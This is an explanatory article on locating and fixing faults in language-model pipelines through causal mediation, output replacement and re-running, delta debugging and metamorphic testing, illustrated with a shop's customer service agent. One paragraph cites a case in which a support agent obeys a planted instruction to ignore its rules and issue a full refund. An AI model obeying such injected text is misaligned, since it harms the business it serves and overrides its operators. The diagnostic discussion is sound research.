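# Finding and repairing faults in language model pipelines with causal mediation and counterfactual tests

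## Pipelines, faults and what it means for a component to cause a failure

A language model pipeline is a system of linked components that produce one result. Some components are calls to a language model, each with its own prompt. Others are ordinary software, such as a search over documents (retrieval), a tool that writes to a database, or a check that rejects badly formed output. Engineers also call this a compound AI system, and many customer service agents and coding assistants are built this way. When a pipeline gives a bad result, the developer often has a complete record of what every component received and produced, but still does not know which component to blame or which one to change.

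A developer can test whether a component caused a failure by replacing its output, rerunning everything after it and comparing the new result with the old. Such experiments use ideas from the statistics of cause and effect. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, and a counterfactual test examines what would have happened in the same case if one thing had been different.

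### A customer service agent

An online shop's customer service agent might consist of four language model calls in a row. A query rewriter turns the customer's message into a clear request. A planner states what the customer wants and lists the details, such as the order number. A router picks a tool, such as one for cancelling orders or one for changing addresses. The tool is plain software that acts on the shop's database. A response generator then writes the reply. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, studied a pipeline with this structure on a benchmark of retail service tasks.

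Each of the four components can fail differently. In some of the worst errors Yoon and Kim collected, the rewriter copied a string of product adjectives instead of stating the action, and the planner classified an explicit request to cancel as a request to modify. The router handled a change of shipping address by choosing the tool that changes the items in an order. The response generator wrote a polite reply that omitted the order number and the switch of payment method.

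In an invented example, a customer writes, "Order 4417, two lamps. Please cancel the blue one, I'm keeping the white one." The rewriter condenses this to "Cancel order 4417." The planner records a request to cancel the order, the router picks the tool that cancels whole orders, the tool does so, and the response generator writes, "I have cancelled order 4417 and your refund is on its way." The customer sees the mistake in this message, but the message accurately reports what happened. The router's choice matched the plan, and the plan matched the request that the planner received. The rewriter was the only component that received a correct input and produced a wrong output.

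That last observation works as a rough test. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), which presents a method for tracing failures in multi-agent systems, treats a step as the root cause if it produced an incorrect output from valid inputs. If an earlier step accounts for the error, the search moves upstream. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of language models that diagnose faults in cloud services, lists "confused provenance" among the models' reasoning failures. For example, a web server logs an error that occurred in a downstream service, and the model concludes that the web server is the root cause.

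The component that does the damage, like the component that reports it, is not necessarily the one that caused the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to issue the refund, calls the refund tool and sends the customer a polite message. Shah calls it a category error to blame the step that called the refund tool, because the call followed mechanically from the decision one step earlier.

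Blaming the first error isn't safe either. If the rewriter in the lamp case had also misspelled the customer's name, that early error would have had no bearing on the cancellation. *SETA* (2026), a statistical method for assigning faults in compound AI systems, starts from the warning that blaming the first component to fail in a sequence may mislead.

### The pipeline as a structural causal model

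Saying that the rewriter caused the failure means that with a better rewrite, the white lamp would still be on order. This is a claim about a run that never took place, and the standard notation for such claims is largely the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the notation's central object, the structural causal model, as having four parts: background variables, which are determined by factors outside the model; variables inside the model; a function for each inside variable that computes it from other inside variables and background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables.

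The shop's agent fits this almost word for word. Write X for the customer's message, S for the state of the shop's database before the run, and U₁ to U₄ for the random draws by which each language model call picks its words. Then:

- M₁ = f₁(X, U₁), the rewriter's output
- M₂ = f₂(M₁, U₂), the plan
- M₃ = f₃(M₂, U₃), the router's choice of tool
- D = g(M₃, S), what the tool does and returns
- M₄ = f₄(X, M₃, D, U₄), the reply
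- Y = h(X, D, M₄), the outcome: 1 if the customer got what they asked for, 0 if not

Each equation works in one direction only, so the plan depends on the rewrite but not the reverse. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, stresses that a model's causal assumptions lie in its missing arrows. Here X is missing from f₃ because the router does not receive the customer's message, which can affect it only through the rewriter and the planner. X does appear in f₄, because the response generator in Yoon and Kim's pipeline had access to the customer's query as well as the router's output. In the lamp case it could have detected the mismatch, but by then the tool had already cancelled the order.

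An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and lets everything after it respond. Pearl's do-operator expresses this as do(M₁ = m), which replaces the function for M₁ with the constant m and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For the shop, that means replacing f₁ with the fixed output "Cancel the blue lamp in order 4417 and keep the white lamp", then running the planner, router, tool and response generator as usual. The definition assumes that changing one function doesn't change the others. That assumption can be risky in biology or economics, but it mostly holds in software because overwriting the rewriter's output doesn't change the planner's prompt or its model.

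The total effect of such a change is the difference it makes to the expected outcome when all later components respond. Let m be the rewrite in the record and m* a reference output, a known or presumed correct output that the developer substitutes for the component's own. For a given message, the total effect is then

E[Y | do(M₁ = m*)] − E[Y | do(M₁ = m)].

For example, if eight of ten re-runs succeed with the corrected rewrite and one of ten succeeds when the developer restores the original, the estimate is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

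A mediator is a later component that carries part of an earlier component's effect. The planner and the router are mediators between the rewriter and the outcome. The share of an effect that passes through a given mediator is the indirect effect, and the share that bypasses it is the direct effect.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. It is easy to ask a question at one level and answer it at another.

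Association is about which things occur together, such as how often recorded runs fail when the rewrite leaves out an item that the customer named. This is a conditional probability, P(y | x), which a developer can calculate by counting log entries. Much of what engineers know about agent failures is of this kind. For example, *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) searched a collection of faults for regular pairings of symptom and root cause, and found that 19 of the unhandled exceptions in the collection, about 42%, had the root-cause label "error propagation failures".

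Intervention concerns what happens if somebody acts, such as how often runs would fail if a developer made every rewrite name every item. This probability is written P(y | do(x)). It can be quite different from the count in the logs, because long and tangled messages may both cause omissions in the rewrite and separately confuse the response generator, which reads the same message. Runs with omissions would then fail often, but restoring the missing items would help less than one would expect from the logs.

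A counterfactual concerns a single case that has already happened. For example, in the run about order 4417, would the white lamp still be on order if the rewriter had mentioned both lamps? Pearl writes P(yₓ | x′, y′) for the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred.

A worked example in Bareinboim and colleagues shows how far the three can diverge. In their imaginary population, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Giving everyone the drug would still lower survival, since 25% would survive if every patient had to take it and 40% would if nobody did. This happens because the doctors in the model prescribe mostly to patients with a particular symptom, only people with a natural resistance to the disease show that symptom, and the drug helps them while harming everyone else. About 2% of the untreated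 patients who died would have lived had they taken it. All these numbers come from the same few equations. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all models, data from a lower level are not enough to answer questions at a higher one.

Finding what caused a pipeline to fail therefore requires re-running it, not just reading its transcript. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a person or model labelling a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They cite a study that catalogued 14 failure modes from 150 transcripts and found that verification failures are also frequent in successful runs.

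### Cause, route and remedy

Even when we can re-run a pipeline, we need to define "the component that caused the failure." *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for attributing and repairing agent failures, uses a definition from the literature on actual causation: a step is responsible if replacing it and re-running the later steps changes the final outcome. In the lamp example, the white lamp is saved by a correct rewrite, by a correct plan ("cancel one item: blue lamp") in place of the planner's own, or by a correct choice of tool in place of the router's. By this definition, three of the four components are responsible for the failure, all except the response generator.

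*HPFA* (2026), which deals with failures in multi-step reasoning, breaks such ties by convention. The root cause is the earliest step whose correction could recover the outcome, and later repairable steps count as its consequences. In the lamp example, this makes the rewriter the root cause, which seems right. But the rule requires only that *some* replacement would rescue the run. Suppose the rewriter and planner had done well and only the router had erred. A rewrite that named the correct tool might still have rescued the run, and the convention would then wrongly identify the rewriter as the root cause. *HPFA* requires the replacement to have the same granularity as the original, which excludes some of these cases but not all.

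Deciding which component caused the failure takes a rule as well as an experiment. How the effect travelled is a separate question. In the lamp case it went through the planner and the router to the cancellation tool, and any of them could in principle have softened the error or made it worse. Where a change would help is a third question. The developer could change the rewriter's prompt, show the planner the customer's original message, or add a check that asks for confirmation before any whole-order cancellation. Only the first of these changes is made where the fault arose.

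The answers can differ. Yoon and Kim's central claim is that the component most responsible for a failure is not necessarily the best place to intervene. In *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark for models that diagnose failed agent runs, Canale and Soulis (2026) give credit for an intervention that works and note that it need not fall on the earliest cause. One reason to expect this difference is that the cause of the lamp failure is a fact about one run, whereas a new prompt applies to every later message the shop receives, including those the old prompt would have handled well.

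### What is easier and what is harder than in medicine

In most fields that use causal inference, nobody can test the same case twice. Pearl's standard example is a trial in which equal proportions of patients die with and without a treatment. The treatment may have done nothing, or it may have killed some patients and saved as many others, and the trial results would be the same either way. Retesting a case is much easier in a pipeline, because its functions are prompts, models and code that the developer can call at will. The record holds every intermediate output, and the developer can overwrite one with a line or two of code. The developer can also check the missing arrows, at least where components share no hidden memory, because the code shows what text goes into each prompt. When the developer sets a component's output, a tangled message no longer influences that value, which removes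 the hidden common cause that confounds a count of log entries.

The first complication is randomness. Pearl's single-case counterfactual changes one thing and holds the whole background fixed, including the random draws. An ordinary re-run keeps the message and the earlier outputs but makes new draws for every later component, so a success after the rewriter's correction may be partly luck. Shah therefore repeats each re-run and reports a distribution of outcomes. Setting the sampling temperature to zero should make the model always pick the most likely word, but the output of hosted models still varies with rounding in the arithmetic and with how many requests the server handles together. Exact repetition may therefore be impossible, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp also warn. The developer usually learns the effect of an intervention given the run up to that point, which is more specific than an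 average over all customers but weaker than a true counterfactual.

Unlike a drug dose, which is a number, a customer's message can be rewritten correctly in many ways, so a mismatch with the reference output need not be an error. Yoon and Kim at first collected every output whose text differed from the reference. This included paraphrases, such as a rewrite in the third person, so they switched to cases in which a language model judge had found a real difference in meaning. Replacement text can also contain more than the correction. To prevent a diagnosing model from passing advice to the agent, Canale and Soulis delete free-text fields such as "reason" from the replacement action before executing it.

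Tools that change outside data also complicate re-runs. The cancellation of order 4417 is recorded in the shop's database, so a re-run on the live system would start with the order already cancelled and might send the customer another e-mail. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services as limits on such comparisons, because they cannot be rebuilt from the transcript alone. Researchers mostly avoid the problem by not using live systems. Shah uses mock tools and leaves real side effects out of scope. Canale and Soulis built a simulated retailer in which refunds, cancellations and e-mails are entries in a data structure, and their software can restore that structure exactly to its state before the chosen step.

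## Replacing one component's output and re-running the rest

With a simulated shop whose database can return to an earlier state, a developer can test the components of a failed run one at a time. For order 4417 the test goes like this:

1. Record the failed run: the customer's message, each component's output and the state of the database at the start.
2. Restore the database and replace one component's output with a reference output, such as a rewrite that mentions both lamps.
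3. Run every later component again. The earlier ones keep their recorded outputs.
4. Score the new result, for example by checking whether the white lamp is still on order.
5. Return to the recorded run and repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other components.
6. Do the same for many cases, and average the change in score for each component.

The re-run separates errors that caused the failure from harmless ones, such as a misspelled name. Some tools skip the re-run. *LIDL* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), which finds defects in software built on language models, has a model judge, without executing anything, whether correcting a given file would remove the defect.

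A single case shows only what would have fixed this order. To decide what to work on next, a developer usually needs an average over hundreds of cases, because the average shows which component's improvement would do the most good overall.

### Error analysis by parts

Engineers used this test on image systems before they built pipelines out of language models. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls it "error analysis by parts" and explains it with a system that looks for Siamese cats. A detector crops a photograph to the cat, and a classifier decides whether the cat is Siamese. If the detector crops to a pile of rocks instead and the classifier reports no Siamese cat, the detector is clearly at fault. The fault is harder to assign when the cat is badly cropped, because a skilled person might still have recognised the breed. Ng then gives the classifier a hand-drawn crop, and attributes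 the error to the detector if the classifier's output is now correct and to the classifier if it is still wrong.

In a longer pipeline, Ng starts with the first component. The developer corrects component A's output and runs B and C. If the final answer is now right, the developer attributes the failure to A and stops analyzing that case. If not, the developer corrects B's output, then attributes the failure to B if the answer is now right and to C otherwise. Each failure is attributed to exactly one component, so the developer can count the failures for each. These counts depend somewhat on the order of correction. In Ng's self-driving example, one component finds cars and another finds pedestrians, and neither uses the other's output, so the developer has to choose which to correct first. Ng accepts that swapping them may give slightly different results and considers either order good enough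 for deciding which component to work on.

In the Stanford lecture slides *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng keeps each correction in place while adding the next. The example is a made-up face recognition system that starts at 85% accuracy. Perfect background removal raises accuracy to 85.1%, perfect face detection to 91% and perfect eye segmentation to 95%. Correcting the nose and then the mouth segmentation raises it to 96% and 97%, and a perfect final classifier raises it to 100%. Face detection and eye segmentation give the largest gains, so Ng concludes that they have the most room for improvement.

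The last three points in that sequence come from errors that the classifier makes even with perfect inputs. Correcting only one component at a time would make the classifier look far worse. Its correct output is the pipeline's right answer, so substituting it would raise accuracy from 85% to 100% however good the classifier was. Any design that corrects components one at a time has this problem with the last component.

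Replacement can also show that no single component is at fault. Ng describes a car whose detectors and path planner each do as well as a person given the same inputs, but the car still drives worse than a person who can see the road. The planner might need the positions of the lane markings, which no component provides. In that case, Ng recommends redesigning the pipeline.

### Correcting an image captioning system by hand

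Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, ran the test at scale on a system that writes captions for photographs. A visual detector uses a 1,000-word vocabulary to list what it finds in the picture. A language model of the older statistical kind turns those words into 500 candidate captions without access to the picture. A reranker then picks the caption that best fits the image.

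Nushi and colleagues paid crowdworkers to correct each component's output for 1,000 images. For the detector, the workers added and removed objects and activities. For the language model, they flagged captions that made no sense or read badly, and the researchers removed these from the list. For the reranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions. The researchers put each correction back into the running system, and crowdworkers rated the final captions in separate tasks.

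| Corrected component | Images with a satisfactory caption |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three, in sequence | 86.9% |

The experiment showed that improving the reranker helped more than improving the detector, the opposite of what the system's designers had assumed. But the three corrections are not quite comparable. The workers could only remove the language model's bad captions, not write better ones, so 59.3% is what a good filter would achieve, and a better language model might achieve more. The reranker has the advantage of coming last, so the caption the workers chose became the final one. Even then, a good result was not guaranteed, because for 19.2% of the images, most workers found no suitable caption among the ten.

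Some corrections made the captions worse. When the workers corrected only the verbs in the detector's output, the share of satisfactory captions fell slightly, from 57.8% to 57.1%, because the language model could not always build a sensible sentence from the corrected verbs. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After "computer" was removed from the list, the language model gave a bear in glasses such a low probability that it wrote about a person instead. Corrections also slightly lowered the ratings of some captions that had been satisfactory, which a developer who tests only failed cases will miss.

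A replacement test measures how much a correct output helps the later components as they are now. A low score for the detector's activities doesn't mean that activities are unimportant. Nushi and colleagues recommend pairing improvements to the detector with a more capable language model.

All the corrections and ratings cost $1,850, including $900 for the language model. The method also needs intermediate outputs that people can read and correct. Pipelines of language models mostly meet that condition because their components exchange text. A stronger model can also write the reference outputs instead of the crowdworkers.

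### Perfect evidence for a retrieval system

Researchers now often apply the test to systems that search for documents before answering. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) presents a system that answers business questions in several steps, each of which may need a different database or document store. The researchers gave it one kind of correct information at a time: which data sources to search, the plan of steps, the intermediate answers, or the evidence for every step. With the correct evidence, it answered 97% to 99% of the questions, so it had little trouble interpreting evidence or writing answers.

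Faults further upstream are harder to locate. Correct evidence makes up for a bad search, but also for a bad plan or a wrong choice of store. The researchers could separate these only because they had also tested the other conditions. In most comparisons, correct plans and correct intermediate answers each raised accuracy more than the correct choice of stores did. In general, a successful replacement is better evidence that the later components work when given good input than that the replaced component was at fault, because a reference output also corrects for every earlier error.

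Replacement text may also help for reasons unrelated to its correctness, such as its length or general topic. *Tessera* (2026), a study of retrieval from web pages, controls for this by comparing the passage that contains the answer with an arbitrary passage of similar length from the same page. Inserting the arbitrary passage did not change accuracy overall. Accuracy was 16.7 to 50.3 percentage points higher with the correct passage than with the arbitrary one, depending on the dataset, which is good evidence that the passage's content caused the improvement.

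Testing a component on perfect input does not show how well it will perform on real input. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (2026) examines tests in which a language model ranks products from a list that always contains the right one. These tests compare rerankers fairly. But the retrieval methods in the study included the right product in their first 100 suggestions only 2% to 19% of the time, and on those lists no language model reranker beat an ordinary recommendation method. The paper recommends reporting results for both perfect and real input.

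### A diagnosis of the customer service pipeline

Yoon and Kim applied component replacement to their four-part pipeline on 500 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini ran all four components, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated a reference output for every component on every task, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash served as judge. Using models from three companies reduces the risk that the judge scores outputs higher because they resemble its own. The experiment covers only the agent's first action in each task, because after that the components no longer each have a single well-defined reference.

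The judge compares each component's output with its reference and gives it a severity between 0 and 0.99, where 0 means no fault. A failure index adds up the severities on a logarithmic scale:

F = −Σ log(1 − sevᵢ)

A severity of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the index, 0.9 adds 2.30 and 0.99 adds 4.61, so one grave fault counts for more than several small ones. The causal contribution of component i is the amount by which F falls when its reference output, Sᵢ*, replaces its own and the later components run again:

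ΔFᵢ = F − F(do(Mᵢ = Sᵢ*))

Suppose that in the lamp case the judge gives the rewriter and the planner a severity of 0.7 each, the router 0.9 and the reply 0.5. Then F = 1.20 + 1.20 + 2.30 + 0.69, or about 5.40. With the reference rewrite, all the later components work correctly and F drops to zero, so the rewriter's contribution is 5.40, which correctly ranks it first. A reference plan removes everything except the rewriter's own 1.20, so the planner's contribution is 4.20. Replacing the router's choice removes 2.30 for the router and 0.69 for the reply, which gives 3.00 when the unrounded terms are added. The reply's own contribution is 0.69.

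Yoon and Kim found the following average contributions on the retail tasks and on a smaller set of airline tasks:

| Component | Retail (500 tasks) | Airline (37 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Query rewriter | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Planner | 0.817 | 1.453 |
| Router | 1.018 | 1.690 |
| Response generator | 0.589 | 0.664 |

The router also ranked first on the retail tasks when Yoon and Kim built the agent from other models. It scored 1.564 with Meta's Llama 4 Scout and, on a sample of 50 tasks, 1.148 with Alibaba's Qwen3-32b. They conclude that the router is the pipeline's main bottleneck, which makes it more surprising that adding corrections to its prompt did not help.

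### What the failure index measures

We should be cautious about the reply's 0.69 in the lamp example. Replacing the reply cannot restore the white lamp, because the tool has already cancelled the order. The customer would also wrongly read that only the blue lamp was cancelled, because the reference reply was written for a run that went well. F falls even though the result is no better and arguably worse.

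It falls because F contains the severity of the very component that the experimenter has replaced. Assuming that the judge finds no fault with a reference output when comparing it with itself, we can split each contribution in two:

ΔFᵢ = −log(1 − sevᵢ) + the fall in the later components' terms

The first part is the judge's original verdict on the component, which requires no re-run. Only the second part reflects an effect on the rest of the pipeline. The response generator is the last component, so its 0.589 comes entirely from the first part.

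Yoon and Kim's averages give a rough estimate of how much the replacements affect later components across the whole pipeline. If no replacement affected later components, the four contributions would add up to F. In the lamp example they add up to 13.3, about two and a half times F, because repairing an early error also removes the later ones. On the retail tasks they add up to 2.78, compared with an average F of 2.45, and on the airline tasks to 4.01, compared with an average F of 3.63. About nine tenths of the total therefore comes from the judge's assessment of each output on its own, and the remaining tenth from the net improvement in later components. Improvements on some tasks may have cancelled out deterioration on others, so the gross effects could be larger.

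Only the reply is scored after the router, and a perfect reply would lower F by 0.589 on average, so at least 0.43 of the router's 1.018 must be its own severity. The router may well be the weakest component, but most of the evidence for this seems to be the judge's poor ratings of its outputs, which a developer could have seen without re-running anything.

Yoon and Kim test whether F reflects the agent's behaviour. On a separate set of 111 tasks, F averaged 1.87 when the agent's first action used the same tool as the reference and 4.69 when it did not, and the correlation between F and a matching tool was −0.90. So F has some relation to behaviour. But the tool's name is part of the router's output, which the judge scores against the same reference. A router severity of 0.95, which the judge gave to some wrong choices of tool, adds 3.0 to F, more than the gap of 2.81 between the averages.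 The comparison would look much the same if F were unrelated to whether the customer got the right result.

The diagnosis also used quite different tasks, on which the agent's tool already matched the reference in 97.6% of cases, compared with 37.8% of the 111, and the correlation was only −0.45. So the router's high contribution in the diagnosis can't come mainly from choosing the wrong tool. In a sample from the 111 tasks, most of the router's differences from the reference were in the details it passed to the tool, such as an item's description instead of the shop's catalogue number. Such an error could easily make a real order fail, but F does not show whether it did.

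The experimenter could easily fix this by leaving the replaced component's own term out of the comparison or by scoring only the final state of the shop's database. With the second method, replacing the reply would not change the score, and the router would get credit only for orders that its correct output fixed.

### Disturbing the input and following the deviations

Reference outputs take a lot of work to produce, and for some components nobody knows the right answer. *SETA* avoids them by running each test case twice, once unchanged and once with a disturbance such as fog or noise added to a photograph. Each component must satisfy rules about how its two outputs relate. An object detector, for instance, must not find new objects in the foggy picture, and the objects it still finds must keep their labels and almost the same positions. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. A component's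 score is essentially the share of failing tests in which it broke one of its rules.

*SETA* reports results for a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, in which a detector passes certain objects to specialised classifiers. Under simulated fog, the detector scored 0.45, the speed sign classifier 0.30 and the main signal classifier 0.10. In a simpler check on three image classifiers, the method estimated each one's accuracy to within about two percentage points, which was not precise enough to rank them correctly. It ranked a custom network last, but another network had the lowest true accuracy, at 79.8% compared with the custom network's 80.0%.

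The experiment intervenes on the input to the whole system, so it can establish that fog changes the outputs, and which ones. It can't establish which component was responsible, and *SETA* describes the scores as correlational. For example, a component's score also rises when the component runs in only one of the two versions. If fog hides a speed sign from the detector, the speed-sign classifier never runs, and its score rises because of the detector's mistake. The definition of failure is circular in much the same way as F, because a test counts as failed if any component breaks a rule, even if the final result doesn't suffer.

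A developer could go further by giving the classifiers the detector's output from the clear picture while leaving the fog in place. This would be component replacement, and the undisturbed run would already have produced the reference output.

*SETA*'s experiments cover only image and text recognition systems. For the shop's agent, a similar rule might require the plan to stay the same when a customer words a request differently. This would expose an unstable planner, but not a rewriter that always leaves out the second item, since the two runs would agree.

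### Shrinking the input until the failure disappears

Delta debugging is a software testing technique from the late 1990s for finding the part of an input that triggers a failure. The tester cuts the input into pieces, keeps a subset that still produces the failure and cuts again. The search ends when removing any single remaining piece makes the failure go away. The technique requires a way to recognise a wrong result, but no reference output for any component.

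Zhu, Mansur and colleagues (2026), in *Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems*, used delta debugging on an Amazon service that checks contracts against the data an analyst has entered from them. The service kept reporting that identical account numbers were different. The researchers had labelled the 502 paragraphs of instructions, contract text and data in its input, and instructed the model to cite the ones it used. It cited 21. Starting from those, the search took 28 runs to narrow them to three: an instruction, a piece of the contract and a piece of the data. The instruction required 12-digit account numbers to "strictly match", with no allowance for hyphens. After the developers corrected it, the error disappeared.

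Because a language model may answer differently each time, Zhu and colleagues test each subset repeatedly and count it as triggering the failure only if enough of the runs fail. They write the beginning of the model's response, quoting only the chosen passages, and let the model finish it, instead of simply deleting text.

Narrowing the search from 502 paragraphs to 21 depends on the model citing everything that mattered, because the search could not find a paragraph that caused the error among the other 481. Zhu and colleagues tested whether models do this with questions about an invented family tree. When they removed the cited passages, ten of eleven models answered at most 5% of the questions correctly. Llama 4 Maverick answered 23.3% correctly because it found longer routes through the family tree. With only the cited passages, all eleven models answered every question correctly. These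 results support the method, but they mostly concern questions that the models could answer. A model may cite its sources less completely when it is making a mistake.

The final set of passages is enough to produce the failure, and within that set every passage is necessary. A necessary passage can still be correct, as the contract and the data were, and it took further inspection to find that the instruction was the problem. The search also does not identify which component of a pipeline is at fault. A developer could use replacement to find the component and delta debugging to find the part of its input that causes the failure.

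Deleting text can also change the right answer. If we remove "the blue one" and "I'm keeping the white one" from the message about order 4417, the customer seems to be asking to cancel the whole order, and "Cancel order 4417" becomes a good rewrite. A search that keeps using the original standard of correctness would wrongly report a failure.

For intermittent errors, Zhu and colleagues instead run the same input ten or more times and treat the most common answer as correct. They score each passage by the share of failing runs that cite it minus the share of passing runs that cite it. This score shows only correlation, and the most common answer can be wrong. In the account number case, the service made the same mistake consistently, so a majority vote would have accepted it.

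In another case, the scores pointed to an instruction that did not specify whether a contract's main text or its amendments took precedence. The researchers had a coding assistant add one sentence giving priority to the amendments. Before the change, the most common citation pattern appeared in six of ten runs. Afterwards, all ten runs followed the same pattern and gave the correct answer. The evidence that the unclear instruction caused the errors comes from rerunning the system with the changed instruction.

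## Separating direct effects from effects carried by later components

Replacing a component's output measures its total effect on the final result, but does not show how that effect arises. Better search results may help because the answering model reads them, or because they let an intermediate component work properly. If most of the benefit passes through the intermediate component, improving that component might achieve nearly as much for less work.

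Suppose a help desk system answers questions from product manuals. Retrieval fetches ten passages, a reranker sorts them, and an answering model reads all ten but relies mostly on the ones at the top. Let X be 1 if the passages contain the full answer and 0 if they contain only part of it. Let M be 1 if the reranker puts the most useful passages first and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the final answer is correct. The reranker is a mediator between retrieval and the answer. Retrieval also affects the answer directly, because the answering model reads the passages whatever their order.

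### Controlled and natural effects

Write M(x) for the ranking that results from retrieval x, and Y(x, m) for the outcome with retrieval set to x and the ranking set to m. The total effect of improving retrieval is then

TE = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))].

The controlled direct effect holds the mediator at the same value in every case:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)].

A developer who is about to install a reranker that always sorts well can use CDE(1) to find the effect of better retrieval once the reranker is in place. CDE(0) applies if the developer plans to remove the reranker and accept poorly sorted results.

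The natural direct effect instead holds the mediator, in each case, at the value it would have had without the change:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))].

The pure direct effect of better retrieval is how much it would improve the pipeline's output if the reranker did not benefit from it. Robins and Greenland (1992) introduced the idea under this name in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*.

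The natural indirect effect leaves retrieval bad and changes only the ranking, to what it would have been with good retrieval:

NIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))].

It measures how much the developer could gain by leaving retrieval alone and bringing the reranker up to that standard. There is no controlled indirect effect, because the answering model still reads the passages whatever value the ranking is fixed at. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) avoided this problem by changing what each part of the causal model receives instead of fixing variables.

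Pearl illustrates the difference between controlled and natural direct effects with a drug that causes headaches. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect for this patient is zero, because adding the drug while keeping aspirin at its level without the drug, which is none, does nothing. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the experimenter gives the patient aspirin both with and without the drug. Retrieval could behave the same way if its extra passages were useful only once the reranker had moved them to the top.

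### A worked example

Suppose the reranker sorts well in 20% of cases when retrieval is bad and in 90% when it is good. The answering model succeeds at these rates:

| | Poor ranking | Good ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Bad retrieval | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Good retrieval | 0.3 | 0.9 |

With bad retrieval, the overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. With good retrieval it is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.84, so the total effect is 0.66.

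The controlled direct effect is 0.2 if the ranking is always poor and 0.4 if it is always good. The natural direct effect is the average of these two figures, weighted by how often bad retrieval produces each ranking, which gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24. The natural indirect effect is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, because a good ranking adds 0.4 to the success rate when retrieval is bad, and good retrieval raises the share of good rankings by 0.7.

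The natural effects add up to 0.52, which is 0.14 short of the total. The missing part is an interaction. A good ranking adds 0.4 when retrieval is bad but 0.6 when it is good, and this extra 0.2, multiplied by the 0.7 rise in good rankings, gives 0.14. It depends on both components, so there is no uniquely correct way to assign it to one of them. A developer can include it in the indirect effect by measuring that effect with retrieval already good:

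E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))] = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

The sum is then exact, since 0.24 + 0.42 = 0.66.

The reranker carries either 42% or 64% of the total effect, depending on the question. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, distinguishes the effect that mediation explains (here 0.28, or 42%) from the effect owed to mediation (here 0.42, or 64%). Improving only the reranker gains 0.28. If the developer improves retrieval but the reranker fails to respond, the gain is 0.42 smaller than it could have been. The ratio between the two measures can be much larger. In Pearl's invented example, a training programme raises the exam pass rate by 46 percentage points, partly by encouraging homework. Homework on its own explains less than 8% of the rise, but about 30% is owed to it. Interactions also occur inside a single model. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in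 *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, found that the effect of changing two internal parts together can differ from the sum of the effects of changing each alone.

### Computing the effects by re-execution

A developer can measure these effects by re-running the pipeline. Four kinds of run supply every number in the example:

| Passages | Ranking | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
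| Bad | Made from the bad passages | 0.18 |
| Good | Made from the good passages (world A) | 0.84 |
| Good | Kept from the run with bad passages (world B) | 0.42 |
| Bad | Taken from the run with good passages | 0.46 |

Yoon and Kim use worlds A and B to study the customer service pipeline. In both worlds, they replace the outputs of every component upstream of the one under study with reference outputs. The component under study runs again on this clean input in world A and keeps its old output in world B. Everything downstream of it then runs again in both worlds.

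The direct effect is the score in world B minus the score in the original run, which is 0.24 in the help desk example. The indirect effect with good input is the score in world A minus the score in world B, which is 0.42. These always add up to the total effect because the score for world B cancels out. Yoon and Kim acknowledge that their indirect effect equals the standard one only if the upstream components and the component under study do not interact. The run in the last row of the table would give the standard effect, 0.46 − 0.18 = 0.28, but their design does not include that run.

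In the lamp case, world A for the planner is the run with the reference rewrite, which lowered the failure index F from 5.40 to zero. World B has the same correct rewrite but keeps the original plan to cancel the whole order. The router reads only the plan, so it makes the same mistake as before, and F is 4.20. The indirect effect through the planner is therefore −4.20, where a negative number means improvement. The direct effect is −1.20, which comes only from removing the rewriter's own severity from the index.

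Freezing a plan is simple, but freezing a ranking can be difficult because the new search may not return all the passages in the old ranking. The developer then has to decide what counts as keeping it, and both the mismatch and the better passages may affect the answering model's output.

### Results for the customer service pipeline

The table shows the average indirect effects that Yoon and Kim measured on the 500 retail tasks. They labelled a case "compensator" if the effect was below −0.05, "amplifier" if it was above 0.05, and "propagator" if it was in between. The table omits the rewriter because no component comes before it.

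| Component | Average indirect effect | Amplifier | Propagator | Compensator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | −0.693 | 40 | 6 | 454 |
| Router | −1.014 | 2 | 7 | 491 |
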